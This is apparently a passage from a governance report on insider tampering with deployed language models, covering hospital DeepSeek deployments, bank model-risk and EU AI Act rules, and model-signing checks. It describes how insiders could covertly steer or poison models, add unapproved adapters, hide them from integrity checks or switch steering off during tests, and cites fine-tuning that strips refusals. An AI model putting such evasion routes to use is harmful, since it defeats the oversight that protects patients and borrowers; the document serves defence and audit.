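Depending on *v*, the model might refuse less often, flatter its users or favour a certain kind of answer. If *c* is too large, the text tends to become incoherent. The formula changes the signals but not the weights, so the stored file remains identical to the approved one and passes a weight integrity check.

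An insider would need control of the inference server, which server administrators have but ordinary users do not. The insider could then steer the model for one department or one hour and stop. An altered weight file can serve as evidence later if someone keeps a copy, but steering may leave traces only in the server's software or memory, and a restart can clear the memory.

The organization should therefore check the inference software as well as the weights. It can also send the same questions to the live service and to a clean copy on a machine the administrator doesn't control. Small differences in wording are normal, but repeated differences in refusals or recommendations would justify an investigation. The test questions should look like ordinary requests and come from ordinary accounts, because an insider who recognizes a test can switch the steering off until it ends.

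There appears to be no public case of an insider steering an employer's model. Many organizations don't check their weights at all, so installing an altered model is easier for an insider than steering the existing one. Steering becomes more attractive once an organization starts checking.

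## DeepSeek in China's leading hospitals: what governance organizations report

An organization can test its model before staff use it and require a second person to approve each change, but outsiders rarely learn whether it does either. Chinese hospitals are a useful case because dozens of them adopted the same family of open-weight models within a few months and publicly announced it. In *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected the announcements of the country's top 100 hospitals and compared them with published research.

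### The search and the 58 deployments

The team took the 100 hospitals from a 2023 ranking based on experts' opinions and research output. They searched each hospital's website and its official account on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and social media app, on 20 May 2025 and again on 28 June. They counted a deployment only if the hospital clearly stated that it was already using DeepSeek and gave some detail about its purpose, performance, risks or management. One researcher classified the announcements, and a second checked all 348 decisions and at first disagreed with 6.6 percent of them.

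The paper reports 58 deployments in 48 hospitals. The first was at the Third Affiliated Hospital of Sun Yat-sen University on 10 February 2025, less than a month after the model's release. Within a month of that date there were 37 deployments in 33 hospitals, according to the full text, though the abstract gives the figure as 37 hospitals.

The hospitals described 64 percent of the 58 deployments as private, which normally means that the model runs on equipment reserved for the hospital. One of these also used a cloud service. The hospitals gave no information about the other 36 percent, so the share of private deployments could be anywhere from 64 to 100 percent. Fewer than half of the announcements named the model version, and those that did all named R1, the model in Bonn's pilot. That name doesn't identify the exact model, because DeepSeek also released several much smaller models under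 it.

Many of the intended uses were clinical. Hospitals wanted help with diagnosis in 35 of the 58 deployments and with recommending treatment or medication in 23. Writing clinical documents (29 deployments) and arranging appointments (28) were also common. Diagnostic errors can injure patients and are more serious than scheduling errors, so one would hope that the hospitals tested carefully before announcing these deployments.

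### What hospitals announced about testing

Only 21 of the 58 announcements (36 percent) mentioned an assessment before use. Thirteen (22 percent) gave results and five (9 percent) named risks. None explained which cases the hospital had tested, who judged the answers or how it calculated the score.

Twelve of the 13 results were accuracy figures, and the other was a response time of under three seconds. The table compares the accuracy figures with those from the 27 studies that Jiang and colleagues found in the research literature.

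| Task | Accuracy in hospital announcements (%) | Accuracy in published studies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 90 to 100 | 62 to 92.5 |
| Treatment and medication | 85 to 95 | 64 to 87 |
| Clinical documentation | 90 to 97.5 | No figures |

The hospitals' numbers are clearly higher, but this doesn't prove that they exaggerated. A hospital may have tested a narrower task on its own patients, and none of the 27 studies examined a model that one of these hospitals had installed. The studies were also small, with a median of 21 test cases, and accuracy measured on so few cases is imprecise. If a model gets 18 of 20 cases right, a hospital can truthfully announce 90 percent accuracy, although the true rate could plausibly be between 68 and 99 percent.

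A high accuracy score also wouldn't rule out tampering, as the experiments with poisoned models showed. The review found no results in the Chinese announcements for fairness, completeness or whether the model's statements had a verifiable source.

### Rules, monitoring and staff access

Five of the 48 hospitals described measures to manage risk. All five mentioned selecting the training data, and two mentioned updating the data and training the model on it. Other measures appeared at only one hospital each: tracing the sources of the model's statements, fine-tuning it on worked reasoning, setting procedures for its use with patients, and making the physician responsible for the final decision. Fudan University Children's Hospital also reported monitoring the model's use in clinical decisions with its own evaluation framework, but published no details of the framework.

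Several of these measures involve changing the model, or at least choosing the data used to change it, so someone at the hospital or a supplier can probably alter the weights. Interest in this kind of work extends beyond the five hospitals. Yicai Global's *Shanghai's Top Hospitals Race to Deploy Medical LLMs to Stay Ahead* describes a department whose hundreds of thousands of medical records could help train models to "think like an expert".

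None of the measures in the review concerns who may retrain the model, edit its system prompt or replace it. No hospital appears to have announced that it retests the model after a change. It is therefore impossible to tell from the public record whether insiders at these hospitals face strict controls or none.

### "Not disclosed" and "not done"

Jiang and colleagues recorded each item as either "yes" or "no or not mentioned". This was the only practical choice when working from announcements, but it doesn't separate items that were absent from items that simply weren't mentioned. Their results are therefore equally compatible with every hospital having tested its model and with 37 of the 58 deployments having had no test at all.

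The team believes that most of the hospitals deployed DeepSeek without a comprehensive assessment, because so little time had passed since its release. This is persuasive for the earliest adopters. A hospital that announced its deployment in February could have tested the model on a few dozen old cases, but could hardly have run a proper trial in several departments. The argument is weaker for hospitals that waited until May or June. The team also accepts that some hospitals may have kept their evaluations private because of confidentiality agreements or because the deployment was still at an early stage.

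A short announcement can leave out a lot. University Hospital Bonn's approval process became public because the team wrote a research article about it. A few paragraphs on the hospital's website might have mentioned none of the conditions.

Announcements favour good news because hospitals write them themselves, partly to impress patients and future staff, and nobody outside can check the figures. A hospital that tested DeepSeek, disliked the results and dropped it would have had nothing to announce, so the review would have missed it. Jiang and colleagues also describe competitive pressure, amplified by social media, to adopt the model quickly and avoid seeming outdated. They argue that Chinese regulation concentrates on the companies that provide AI, which leaves hospitals free to overstate what their models can do.

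Researchers can repeat favorable reports. *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (2025), a comment in a medical journal, credits DeepSeek's systems with a 40-fold increase in efficiency for patient follow-ups. A gain that large is hard to interpret without knowing what the hospital counted. If software sent 40 messages in the time a nurse needs for one phone call, the figure would be correct but would not show that patients received better care.

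Jiang and colleagues suspect that testing is even worse outside the top 100 hospitals. They may be right, since smaller hospitals have fewer specialists who could do the testing, but the review has no data on those hospitals. The review recommends that governments require hospitals to publish how they validated a model and to have an independent party check what they publish.

### American hospitals' answers about testing

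A questionnaire can show whether a hospital took no action or merely did not report any, because the hospital has to choose an answer. The American Hospital Association runs a yearly survey on information technology, and US government researchers analyse the results. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) uses the round of April to September 2024, to which 51 percent of non-federal general hospitals replied. The survey asked what share of its predictive models each hospital had evaluated on its own data. These models estimate risks, such as a patient's chance of developing sepsis, and most are not language models. The table gives the answers of the 1,587 hospitals that used predictive models. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other answers.

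| Type of evaluation | At least a few models (%) | Most or all models (%) | Don't know (%) | None (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82 | 71 | 15 | about 3 |
| Bias | 74 | 57 | 21 | about 5 |
| Monitoring after introduction | 79 | 58 | 18 | about 3 |

These numbers can't be compared directly with the 36 percent in China, although they look far better, because the American hospitals answered a question about testing while the Chinese ones chose what to mention. The questionnaire went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, usually its chief information officer. Very few said their hospital had done no evaluations, but between 15 and 21 percent did not know whether anyone had done them, which is perhaps the most worrying result in the table.

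Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, applied a stricter standard to the same survey, counting a practice only if the hospital applied it to most or all of its predictive models. Among 1,752 hospitals, 47 percent did all three practices and 33 percent did none. Of the hospitals that did none, 28 percent were already using generative (text-writing) AI inside their patient-records system. So a considerable number of hospitals adopted language models without consistently testing the simpler tools they already had.

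Experience with predictive models may not carry over to language models. A hospital can compare a sepsis warning with what happened to the patient, but it has no such simple check for a discharge letter, which may be accurate in every sentence and still omit the most important finding.

In the next round, from April to October 2025, 77 percent of 2,203 hospitals used generative AI, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). Part of the rise from 32 percent in 2024 comes from a broader question, because the 2024 figure covered only AI built into the records system. Use of built-in AI still nearly doubled, to 61 percent in 2025.

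Among the hospitals with generative AI, 29 percent used tools they had developed themselves. Richwine and colleagues think "self-developed" mostly means that a hospital has modified a commercial product, for example by writing prompts for it, so this is probably not the share running their own models. The questionnaire also offered "public domain" as a source, which some hospitals with open-weight models may have ticked, but the paper gives no result for that answer. It also has no figures on testing.

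The questionnaire for 2026 fills part of this gap. The American Hospital Association (2026) now asks hospitals what share of their generative AI tools they have evaluated for accuracy and bias on their own data, and what share they monitor after introduction. However, it no longer asks who developed the tools. Hospitals now distinguish only between tools from the supplier of their records system and tools from any other source, so a chatbot bought from another company falls in the same category as an open-weight model that the hospital retrained.

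### Commercial and European surveys

Commercial surveys are less encouraging. Black Book Research's *U.S. Hospitals Underfund AI Governance as Adoption Accelerates* (2025) reports that only 22 percent of hospitals were highly confident they could give regulators or insurers a complete, auditable explanation of their AI within 30 days. The company surveyed 182 hospital leaders between 15 October and 8 November 2025, according to the Advisory Board (2025), a health-care research firm. The median hospital planned to spend 4.2 percent of its information technology, quality and safety budget on AI governance, compared with 2.3 percent for small hospitals and 6.8 percent for large systems.

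A hospital that has never tried to assemble such an explanation may overestimate or underestimate its ability to do so, but the low figure for confidence is consistent with the many "don't know" answers in the official survey. UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026), a smaller study of just over two dozen leaders of American health systems, similarly found significant gaps in validation and in the environments where hospitals can test AI before using it.

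European evidence is thinner on this point. The WHO Regional Office for Europe's *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems* (2026) draws on a survey from 2024 and 2025, but it covers the readiness of EU member states, including their national strategies and laws. University Medicine Magdeburg in Germany surveyed users of its in-house Llama model two months after launching it in March 2025. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* lists all ten questions, including how often people used the model, whether they liked it and how much time it saved. Twelve of the 91 respondents complained about false answers, such as invented references. The hospital didn't ask whether users knew how to report false answers or whether the model's behaviour had changed since the launch.

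### Committees and independent checks

In the survey of American hospitals that Chang and colleagues analysed, 66 percent of those with predictive AI named a special committee or task force as responsible for evaluating AI, 60 percent named department heads and 41 percent named IT staff. Three-quarters named more than one group.

Chang and colleagues compare this with the "three lines of defense" in finance, where the staff who use a model, a separate risk team and internal auditors each check it. The comparison overstates the protection in hospitals. In finance, the checks work because the risk team and auditors don't answer to the people who built or use the model. A hospital could name a committee, a department head and its IT staff, but have all three rely on test results from the same engineer. If that engineer had hidden a backdoor, all three would approve the model.

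A committee can still be useful when it has definite powers. In the trade magazine *24x7*, Arnett describes the rules Boston Children's Hospital set for its internal chatbot, which uses OpenAI models. They define permitted uses, what evidence a new tool needs before wide use, and how the hospital monitors it afterwards. In the same article, the radiologist Felix Busch suggests asking vendors whether the hospital can keep the model at a fixed version, whether the vendor announces updates, and whether the hospital can test or reverse a change. With an open-weight model, the hospital has to ask its own engineers these questions, and they may be less used to answering them.

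### What the surveys leave out

None of these surveys reports who may fine-tune a model, who approves the change, or whether anyone tests the model again. Most hospitals buy their AI, and the survey designers wanted to know whether hospitals check what they buy. A hospital with good answers could still have no protection against changes made by its own staff. It could test a model in January, let an engineer fine-tune it in March, and truthfully answer in April that it had evaluated all its models. Questions about monitoring come closer to covering such changes, but a hospital that counts complaints from doctors may also call that monitoring.

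A few more specific questions would help:

- How many people can change the weights, the adapters or the system prompt of a model in use, and how many of them work for a supplier?
- Can any of them put a change into use without a second person's approval?
- Which tests did the hospital repeat after the last change, and who ran them?
- Could the hospital show which version was running on a given day last month?

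Asking clinicians instead of managers wouldn't settle these points, because few doctors would know who has permission to replace a model, even though they can report whether they trust it. In *Application, Educational Value, and Ethical Concerns of DeepSeek in Healthcare*, Liu, Xie and colleagues surveyed medical professionals across China about deployment, their own use and the barriers they saw.

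An outside inspector could look at the records directly. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a certification for the responsible use of AI that includes governance as one of its five areas (HIT Consultant, 2026). If its inspectors ask to see the approval and test results for the latest change, the certificate will be stronger evidence than a good answer on a questionnaire.

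We can't infer much about banks and other firms from the hospital figures or from Gartner's survey on prohibited AI tools. Banks may do better than hospitals because they already have risk teams and auditors who check models. But those teams can't check a new adapter or an edited system prompt unless someone tells them about it, and an engineer may consider either change routine maintenance and not report it.

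## One fine-tuned bank model under model-risk rules and the EU AI Act

Banks are used to having their models checked, and American supervisors published detailed guidance on the subject in 2011. An invented example can show how far such rules apply to a retrained language model. Merrow Bank has $200 billion in assets and lends in the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland. Its credit team downloads DeepSeek-V3 to help assess personal loan applicants. An engineer trains a LoRA adapter on 2,000 past loan files, each containing the application, the bank's decision and any repayment record. The assistant reads a new application, writes a one-page assessment and suggests a risk grade from 1 to 10. A loan officer then makes the decision.

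Six months later, the officers complain that the assistant is too harsh on self-employed applicants. The engineer trains a second adapter on newer files and loads it onto the live server on a Friday evening, without telling anyone outside the team.

### Inventory, validation and change control

Model risk is the possibility that a bank suffers losses because it relied on a faulty model or used a sound one for the wrong purpose. Banks limit it by keeping an inventory of their models, having independent staff validate them, controlling changes, and dividing the work so that nobody can make a change alone.

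Merrow's inventory entry should identify the exact base weights, adapter, system prompt and training files, along with the model's owner, permitted use and last validation date. If the entry reads only "DeepSeek-V3, credit assistant", a reader can't tell from it whether the engineer has swapped the adapter.

In independent validation, people who did not build the model check whether it works for its intended purpose. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) covers three parts of this work: reviewing the model's design and data, comparing its outputs with what later happened, and monitoring it in use. The comparison is hard for Merrow because a loan can take years to go bad. Validators could test the assistant on past files that are newer than its training files, but those files show repayment only for applicants who got a loan. If Merrow used to refuse most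 self-employed applicants, the files can't show how many of them would have repaid.

The validators should also check the written assessments. American law requires a lender to give a refused applicant the main reasons, and a loan officer may be tempted to copy them from the assistant. Yang and colleagues' poisoned medical models produced plausible reasons for dangerous advice, so a convincing assessment is poor evidence of what determined the model's grade.

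Change control is a fixed procedure for altering a model in use. It normally includes a written request, tests, approval, installation and a way to restore the previous version. Separation of duties means no one can complete the procedure alone. At Merrow, the engineer would train the adapter, the validators would test it and an operations team would install it. The engineer would not have permission to write files to the live server.

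As with the hospital committees, this separation fails if everyone relies on the engineer's test results. The validators therefore have to run the tests themselves, on the file that will go live.

### The American guidance in force in late 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7, with guidance that the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, lists the other documents that the agencies withdrew. One was the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, which was more relevant to Merrow's project than most.

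A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls through its own risk management. Even for the models the guidance covers, the agencies wrote that they will not criticize a bank for departing from it, although they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

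Oddly, the exclusion means that an old-fashioned scorecard that adds up points for income, debts and missed payments may well be within scope, while a far less transparent language model that does the same job is not. The boundary is also unclear. If the credit team drops the written assessment and has DeepSeek-V3 produce only a risk grade, the output is a number, as with a scorecard, but it still comes from a generative model. The agencies do not define "generative", so Merrow could argue for either reading. Merrow would be wiser to apply the guidance anyway, because the applicant faces the same risk in both cases.

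Some of the new guidance would suit Merrow well if it applied. When a bank customizes a vendor's model, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies regard it as sound practice to document, justify and evaluate the adjustments during validation. An adapter is one such adjustment. But the new guidance has no section on change control or separation of duties, and it mentions conflicts of interest between developers and validators only briefly. SR 11-7 was more specific, and called for banks to let only approved people alter a model's code and to log every change.

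On 4 November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap for generative AI by announcing a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of "super intelligence", a term the agency now uses for AI in general (OCC, *Super Intelligence*, 2026). The framework covers credit decisions, among other uses, and applies more to generative and agentic systems than to other models (OCC, 2026).

The law firm Morrison Foerster summarizes the framework in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A bank may record a system's provenance in its inventory, reassess the system after a material change, and require approval at important stages. Its security controls may also cover the model's integrity. These measures fit the Friday adapter closely, but the framework sets no requirements for banks.

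The OCC recommends classifying a system by the harm it could do rather than how advanced it is. It notes that a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting. This is sensible, but Merrow's credit team could describe its assistant as a drafting tool, since a loan officer makes the decision. Whoever classifies the system should check how often officers depart from the suggested grade, because if they accept it 97 times out of 100, the assistant is doing much more than drafting.

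Smaller lenders mostly answer to state regulators, who supervise about 79 percent of American banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September 2026 the state regulators' umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that state examiners may use for AI. More federal guidance may follow. A joint request for information on generative and agentic AI was still planned in July, according to the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

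### The UK's broader definition

In supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority instead defines a model broadly enough to include qualitative outputs, such as a written assessment of a borrower. Merrow's assistant would therefore count as a model in London whether it wrote a page of text or a single number.

| | US interagency guidance, April 2026 | OCC framework, November 2026 | UK SS1/23 |
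|---|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | OCC examiners | Banks with approval to use internal models for capital requirements |
| Generative AI | Outside the scope | Main subject | Within the definition of a model |
| Inventory | Common industry practice | Optional; may include provenance | Expected |
| Changes to a model | A factor in planning validation; no section on change control | Optional review after material changes | Validation expected to cover material changes |
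| Force | No criticism for departing from it | No requirements for banks | Supervisory expectation, with a senior manager responsible |

The last row may matter most. The UK's SS1/23 requires a bank to give a specific senior manager overall responsibility for model risk, and that person has a strong reason to ask how an adapter reached the live server. SS1/23 has gaps too. It covers only banks with approved internal models, and it predates banks' wide use of language models, so a team could still fail to recognize an adapter as a change to a model.

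### Where the bank would catch the second adapter

The engineer at Merrow isn't malicious and may consider the second adapter a routine update. The table traces the adapter through the bank's controls and shows how each could fail.

| Step | What would expose the adapter | How it could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Somebody compares the entry with the files on the live server | The entry names only the base model |
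| Validation | Validators test the version that is in use | The engineer doesn't report the change, or sends them the first adapter |
| Release | The server accepts only approved files, and only the operations team can install them | The engineer also has administrator rights |
| Monitoring | Grades for self-employed applicants suddenly improve | The change affects too few applicants to stand out |
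| Internal audit | Auditors ask for the approval behind every file in use | The audit comes months later |

Release is the best place to block the adapter, because only this step can stop the change before it affects an applicant. A check at release also doesn't depend on the engineer's honesty. If the engineer has no permission to install files, the Friday update fails and they have to ask the operations team, which will want to see an approval.

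A technical weak point in this control is that vLLM, the inference server in Bonn's system, can be set to accept new adapters while running. With that setting on, anyone who can send the right command to the server can add an adapter without restarting it or changing the approved weights. Merrow should turn the setting off in live use and treat any change to it as a change to the model.

Monitoring would probably catch the engineer's adapter within weeks. Suppose the assistant assesses 400 self-employed applicants a month and the share with good grades rises from 50 to 62 percent. Chance alone would typically move the share by about 2.5 points, so a 12-point rise is easy to see. But a corrupt engineer could make a smaller change, such as favouring only one broker. If that broker sends ten of the 400 applicants, the overall share could rise by at most 2.5 points, which is about as much as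 it typically moves by chance.

The adapter could be missing from the model inventory for several reasons. The credit team may think of it as a setting. The compliance department may have read the footnote in SR 26-2, concluded that generative AI does not belong in the model inventory, and put the assistant on a general software list, where nobody records adapters. Or the inventory may have been correct in January and since gone out of date. The release system could automatically create an inventory entry each time it installs a file, so that no adapter can go live without one.

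### Provider or deployer under the EU AI Act

Merrow also lends to people in Ireland, so it has to consider the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. The compliance department in Bonn concluded that the hospital was a deployer. Merrow has more obligations because it is both a provider and a deployer. It built the credit assistant and runs it, and putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use.

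The assistant is also high-risk, because Annex III of the Act lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud. The Act exempts some listed systems that only do preparatory work, but not those that profile individuals. The assistant profiles people when it predicts from personal data whether they will repay, so it stays high-risk even if a loan officer makes the final decision. A similar assistant for loans to companies would normally fall outside this part of the list.

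The European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026. They are not strictly binding but will influence regulators, according to *AI Act Update* by Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden.

Article 25 covers organizations that start with somebody else's system. The newsletter datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, sets out three ways in which a deployer can take on a provider's duties:

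- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

Merrow would have become a provider in the third way if it had adapted a general-purpose chatbot to assess borrowers. It would have become one in the second way if it had bought a finished credit-assessment system from a vendor and substantially modified it with its own adapter.

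A deployer has much less work to do than a provider. It mainly has to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. Certain deployers, including banks that assess people's creditworthiness, must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* describes a draft questionnaire for this assessment.

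A provider must manage the system's risks throughout its life, check its training data, write technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For credit systems, the provider does this check itself. The Act also requires providers to take suitable measures against poisoned training data and tampered models, but lets them choose the measures. This is one of the few legal duties that directly concern attacks an insider might carry out.

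### When a new adapter is a substantial modification

A change is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose the system was assessed for. A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment.

Suppose Merrow's original documents describe an update every six months, using files in the same format, with a fixed set of tests and limits on how far the results may move. An adapter that follows this plan would not normally be a substantial modification. The Friday adapter has the same purpose as the first one, but the engineer followed no plan and ran none of the required tests. The new adapter may have made the grades less accurate or less fair, which would affect compliance, or it may have improved them. The bank can't tell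 whether the change is a substantial modification until it runs those tests.

If Merrow had bought the system from a vendor, the engineer's adapter could therefore have made the bank a provider in one evening, changing its legal duties without anyone in the legal department knowing.

Further guidance may reduce the uncertainty. In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the Brussels think tank CERRE. CERRE stresses that AI systems change frequently, so a rule that required a full reassessment after every update would be hard to follow. But if a rule ignored small updates, an insider could avoid reassessment by splitting a large change into small ones. Merrow can reduce that risk by comparing each new version with both the previous version and the one it originally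 assessed.

### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The AI Act's high-risk rules no longer start on 2 August 2026, the date many older guides give. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

The duties for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI embedded in products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists credit scoring among the systems that received the extra 16 months.

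In December 2026, Merrow does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements, but it must already take measures to help its staff understand AI. Since 2 August 2026, national authorities have had powers to enforce the parts of the Act that are in effect, although Data Protection Report notes that some countries may still have to set up those authorities.

High-risk systems already in service when the delayed duties begin in December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly. If Merrow introduces its assistant before then, a later adapter could trigger the duties. The bank would then have a financial reason to call every update minor, so the credit team should not decide which updates are significant.

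### The compute threshold for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as DeepSeek-V3, which can do many different tasks and serve as the basis for many systems. Providers of these models have duties concerning the model itself, such as publishing a summary of the training data and having a copyright policy. Someone who fine-tunes such a model might become the provider of a new one. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat the modifier as a provider if the modification uses more than one third of the computing used to train the original.

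A common estimate of the computing needed for training is:

operations = 6 × active weights × tokens

Tokens are the words and parts of words that the model processes. For each token, the computer does about two operations per weight (a multiplication and an addition) to calculate the model's output, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

DeepSeek's technical report gives 14.8 trillion training tokens and 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. Merrow's 2,000 files, at about 5,000 tokens each, come to 10 million tokens. One pass through them gives the following comparison:

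| | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training of DeepSeek-V3 | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| One third of the original | 3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Merrow's fine-tuning | 6 × 37 billion × 10 million | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ |

The first result is plausible. Dividing it by the 2.664 million hours of chip time that DeepSeek reported for the main training run gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, roughly a third of the chip's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. The estimate should count only the active weights, because using all 671 billion would make it 18 times too high and wrongly put the model above 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

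Merrow's training run would have to be about 490,000 times larger to reach the threshold, which would take 4.9 trillion tokens, or almost a billion loan files. Making several passes over the data would still leave the run far below the threshold. Training a LoRA adapter takes somewhat less computation than the formula gives, because it doesn't require calculating updates to the fixed weights.

If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the guidelines provide a substitute threshold. For a model without systemic risk, it is one third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². Merrow would still be about 15,000 times below it.

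How much a model's safety changes has little to do with the amount of computing used to modify it. Guo and colleagues undid most of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals by training all its weights on 100 everyday examples. If those examples averaged 200 tokens, one pass took about 10¹⁵ operations, less than a thousandth of Merrow's run. Training a LoRA adapter on the same examples took a similar amount of computing but did no such damage. Editing a system prompt, as someone did at xAI, can change a model's behavior without any training.

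The Commission's threshold was meant to settle who has to document a general-purpose model. A much lower one could impose those duties on thousands of businesses that had made only small adjustments, with little benefit to anyone. The high-risk rules will still apply to Merrow's credit assistant, however little computing the bank used. But it would be a mistake for the bank to use the same threshold to decide which of its own model changes need review, because small changes like the Friday adapter would never be reviewed.

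## Checking that the weights are the approved ones

To keep out changes like the Friday adapter, Merrow Bank's server has to identify the approved files. File names and sizes are not enough, because an insider can change the numbers in a file and leave both the same. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, offers a free standard and tool for a stricter check, explained in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025).

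### Hashes, manifests and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters. The same data always gives the same hash, but a tiny change gives a completely different one. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3, and adding a full stop to the sentence changes this to ef537f25. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) explains that it is also very hard to find two inputs with the same hash. An insider therefore can't realistically adjust an altered file until its hash matches the approved one.

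A large model consists of many files, so the OpenSSF tool writes a manifest, a list of each file's path and hash. An insider who replaced a file could also replace its hash in the manifest, but a digital signature reveals such a change. The signer keeps a private key secret and can share the matching public key with anyone. A program uses the private key to calculate a signature for the manifest. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this manifest.

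A hospital could use the tool as follows:

1. An engineer downloads the model and verifies the developer's signature. If there is none, the engineer can at least compare the files' hashes with those the repository displays.
2. The engineer fine-tunes the model if necessary, and the training system signs the result immediately.
3. Other staff verify this signature, test those exact files and decide whether to approve them.
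4. An approver signs a manifest of the approved files.
5. Operations staff copy the files, manifest and signature to the live server, which already has the approver's public key.
6. Each time the inference server starts, a checking program verifies the signature, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the manifest. The model loads only if everything matches.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a model early because an insider could alter it between training and publication. It also recommends checking the model one last time just before loading it into memory.

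Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes software that automates the last check. Sigstore is an open-source project for signing software, and Kubernetes is a system for running containers. A small helper container verifies the model first, and if the check fails, the inference server's container does not start.

Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing a model with 1.6 billion weights takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. At that speed, assuming four bytes per weight, a 600-gigabyte model would take about 40 minutes. Staff might be tempted to skip such a long check during an outage. Hashing many files at once shortens the wait. Gan and Ghodsi made hashing up to 269 times faster by moving it to the graphics card.

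### Who signs models in 2026

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM's *Signature verification* explains how to check its Granite models but calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes Google's trial of automatic signing on its model-sharing site, Kaggle. Red Hat lists the Kubernetes software in its catalogue, although Sigstore introduced it as an early version still under development.

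These are technology companies, and most of them only sign models for others to check. DevConf.CZ's *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster* (2026), a conference talk from June, says that organizations sign and verify their containers but "almost never" their AI models. The speaker was promoting the signing tools and gave no count, but the short list of known users fits the claim. A hospital can sign its own approved copy of any model without waiting for the developer to sign it.

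### One changed number and one added adapter

Suppose a hospital has approved a model with 8 billion weights, stored in four files. A server administrator changes one weight in the third file from 0.0173 to 0.0174. That file's hash no longer matches the manifest, so the model doesn't load. If the administrator puts the new hash in the manifest, the manifest's signature is no longer valid, and the model still doesn't load. The checks block the model whether the change is harmless or plants a false fact about insulin.

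The administrator then restores the file, saves an unapproved adapter in another folder and sets the inference server to load it. All four hashes match and the signature is valid, so the model loads and runs with the adapter.

Saving the adapter in the model's own folder would probably have exposed it, since IBM tells users to make sure, before verifying a model, that nobody has added, removed or modified files. But the tool accepts a list of paths to ignore, and an insider who can edit that list could hide an adapter by adding the adapter's path to it.

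The manifest, or a set of signed manifests, therefore has to cover everything that can affect the answers:

- **Adapters.** The server should load only those on the list and accept no new ones while it runs.
- **The system prompt.** Chat applications often keep it in a database, so the hospital needs to export it to a file that it can sign.
- **The tokenizer.** This file converts pieces of text into the numbers that the model processes. Swapping its entries for "increase" and "decrease" could reverse the meaning of an answer.
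- **The configuration.** It includes the chat template, which arranges the system prompt and messages before they reach the model. An insider could add an instruction there without touching the system prompt.
- **The serving code.** A modified inference server could steer the model while every weight stays the same.
- **Compressed copies.** Compression changes the stored numbers, so the original's hashes no longer apply.

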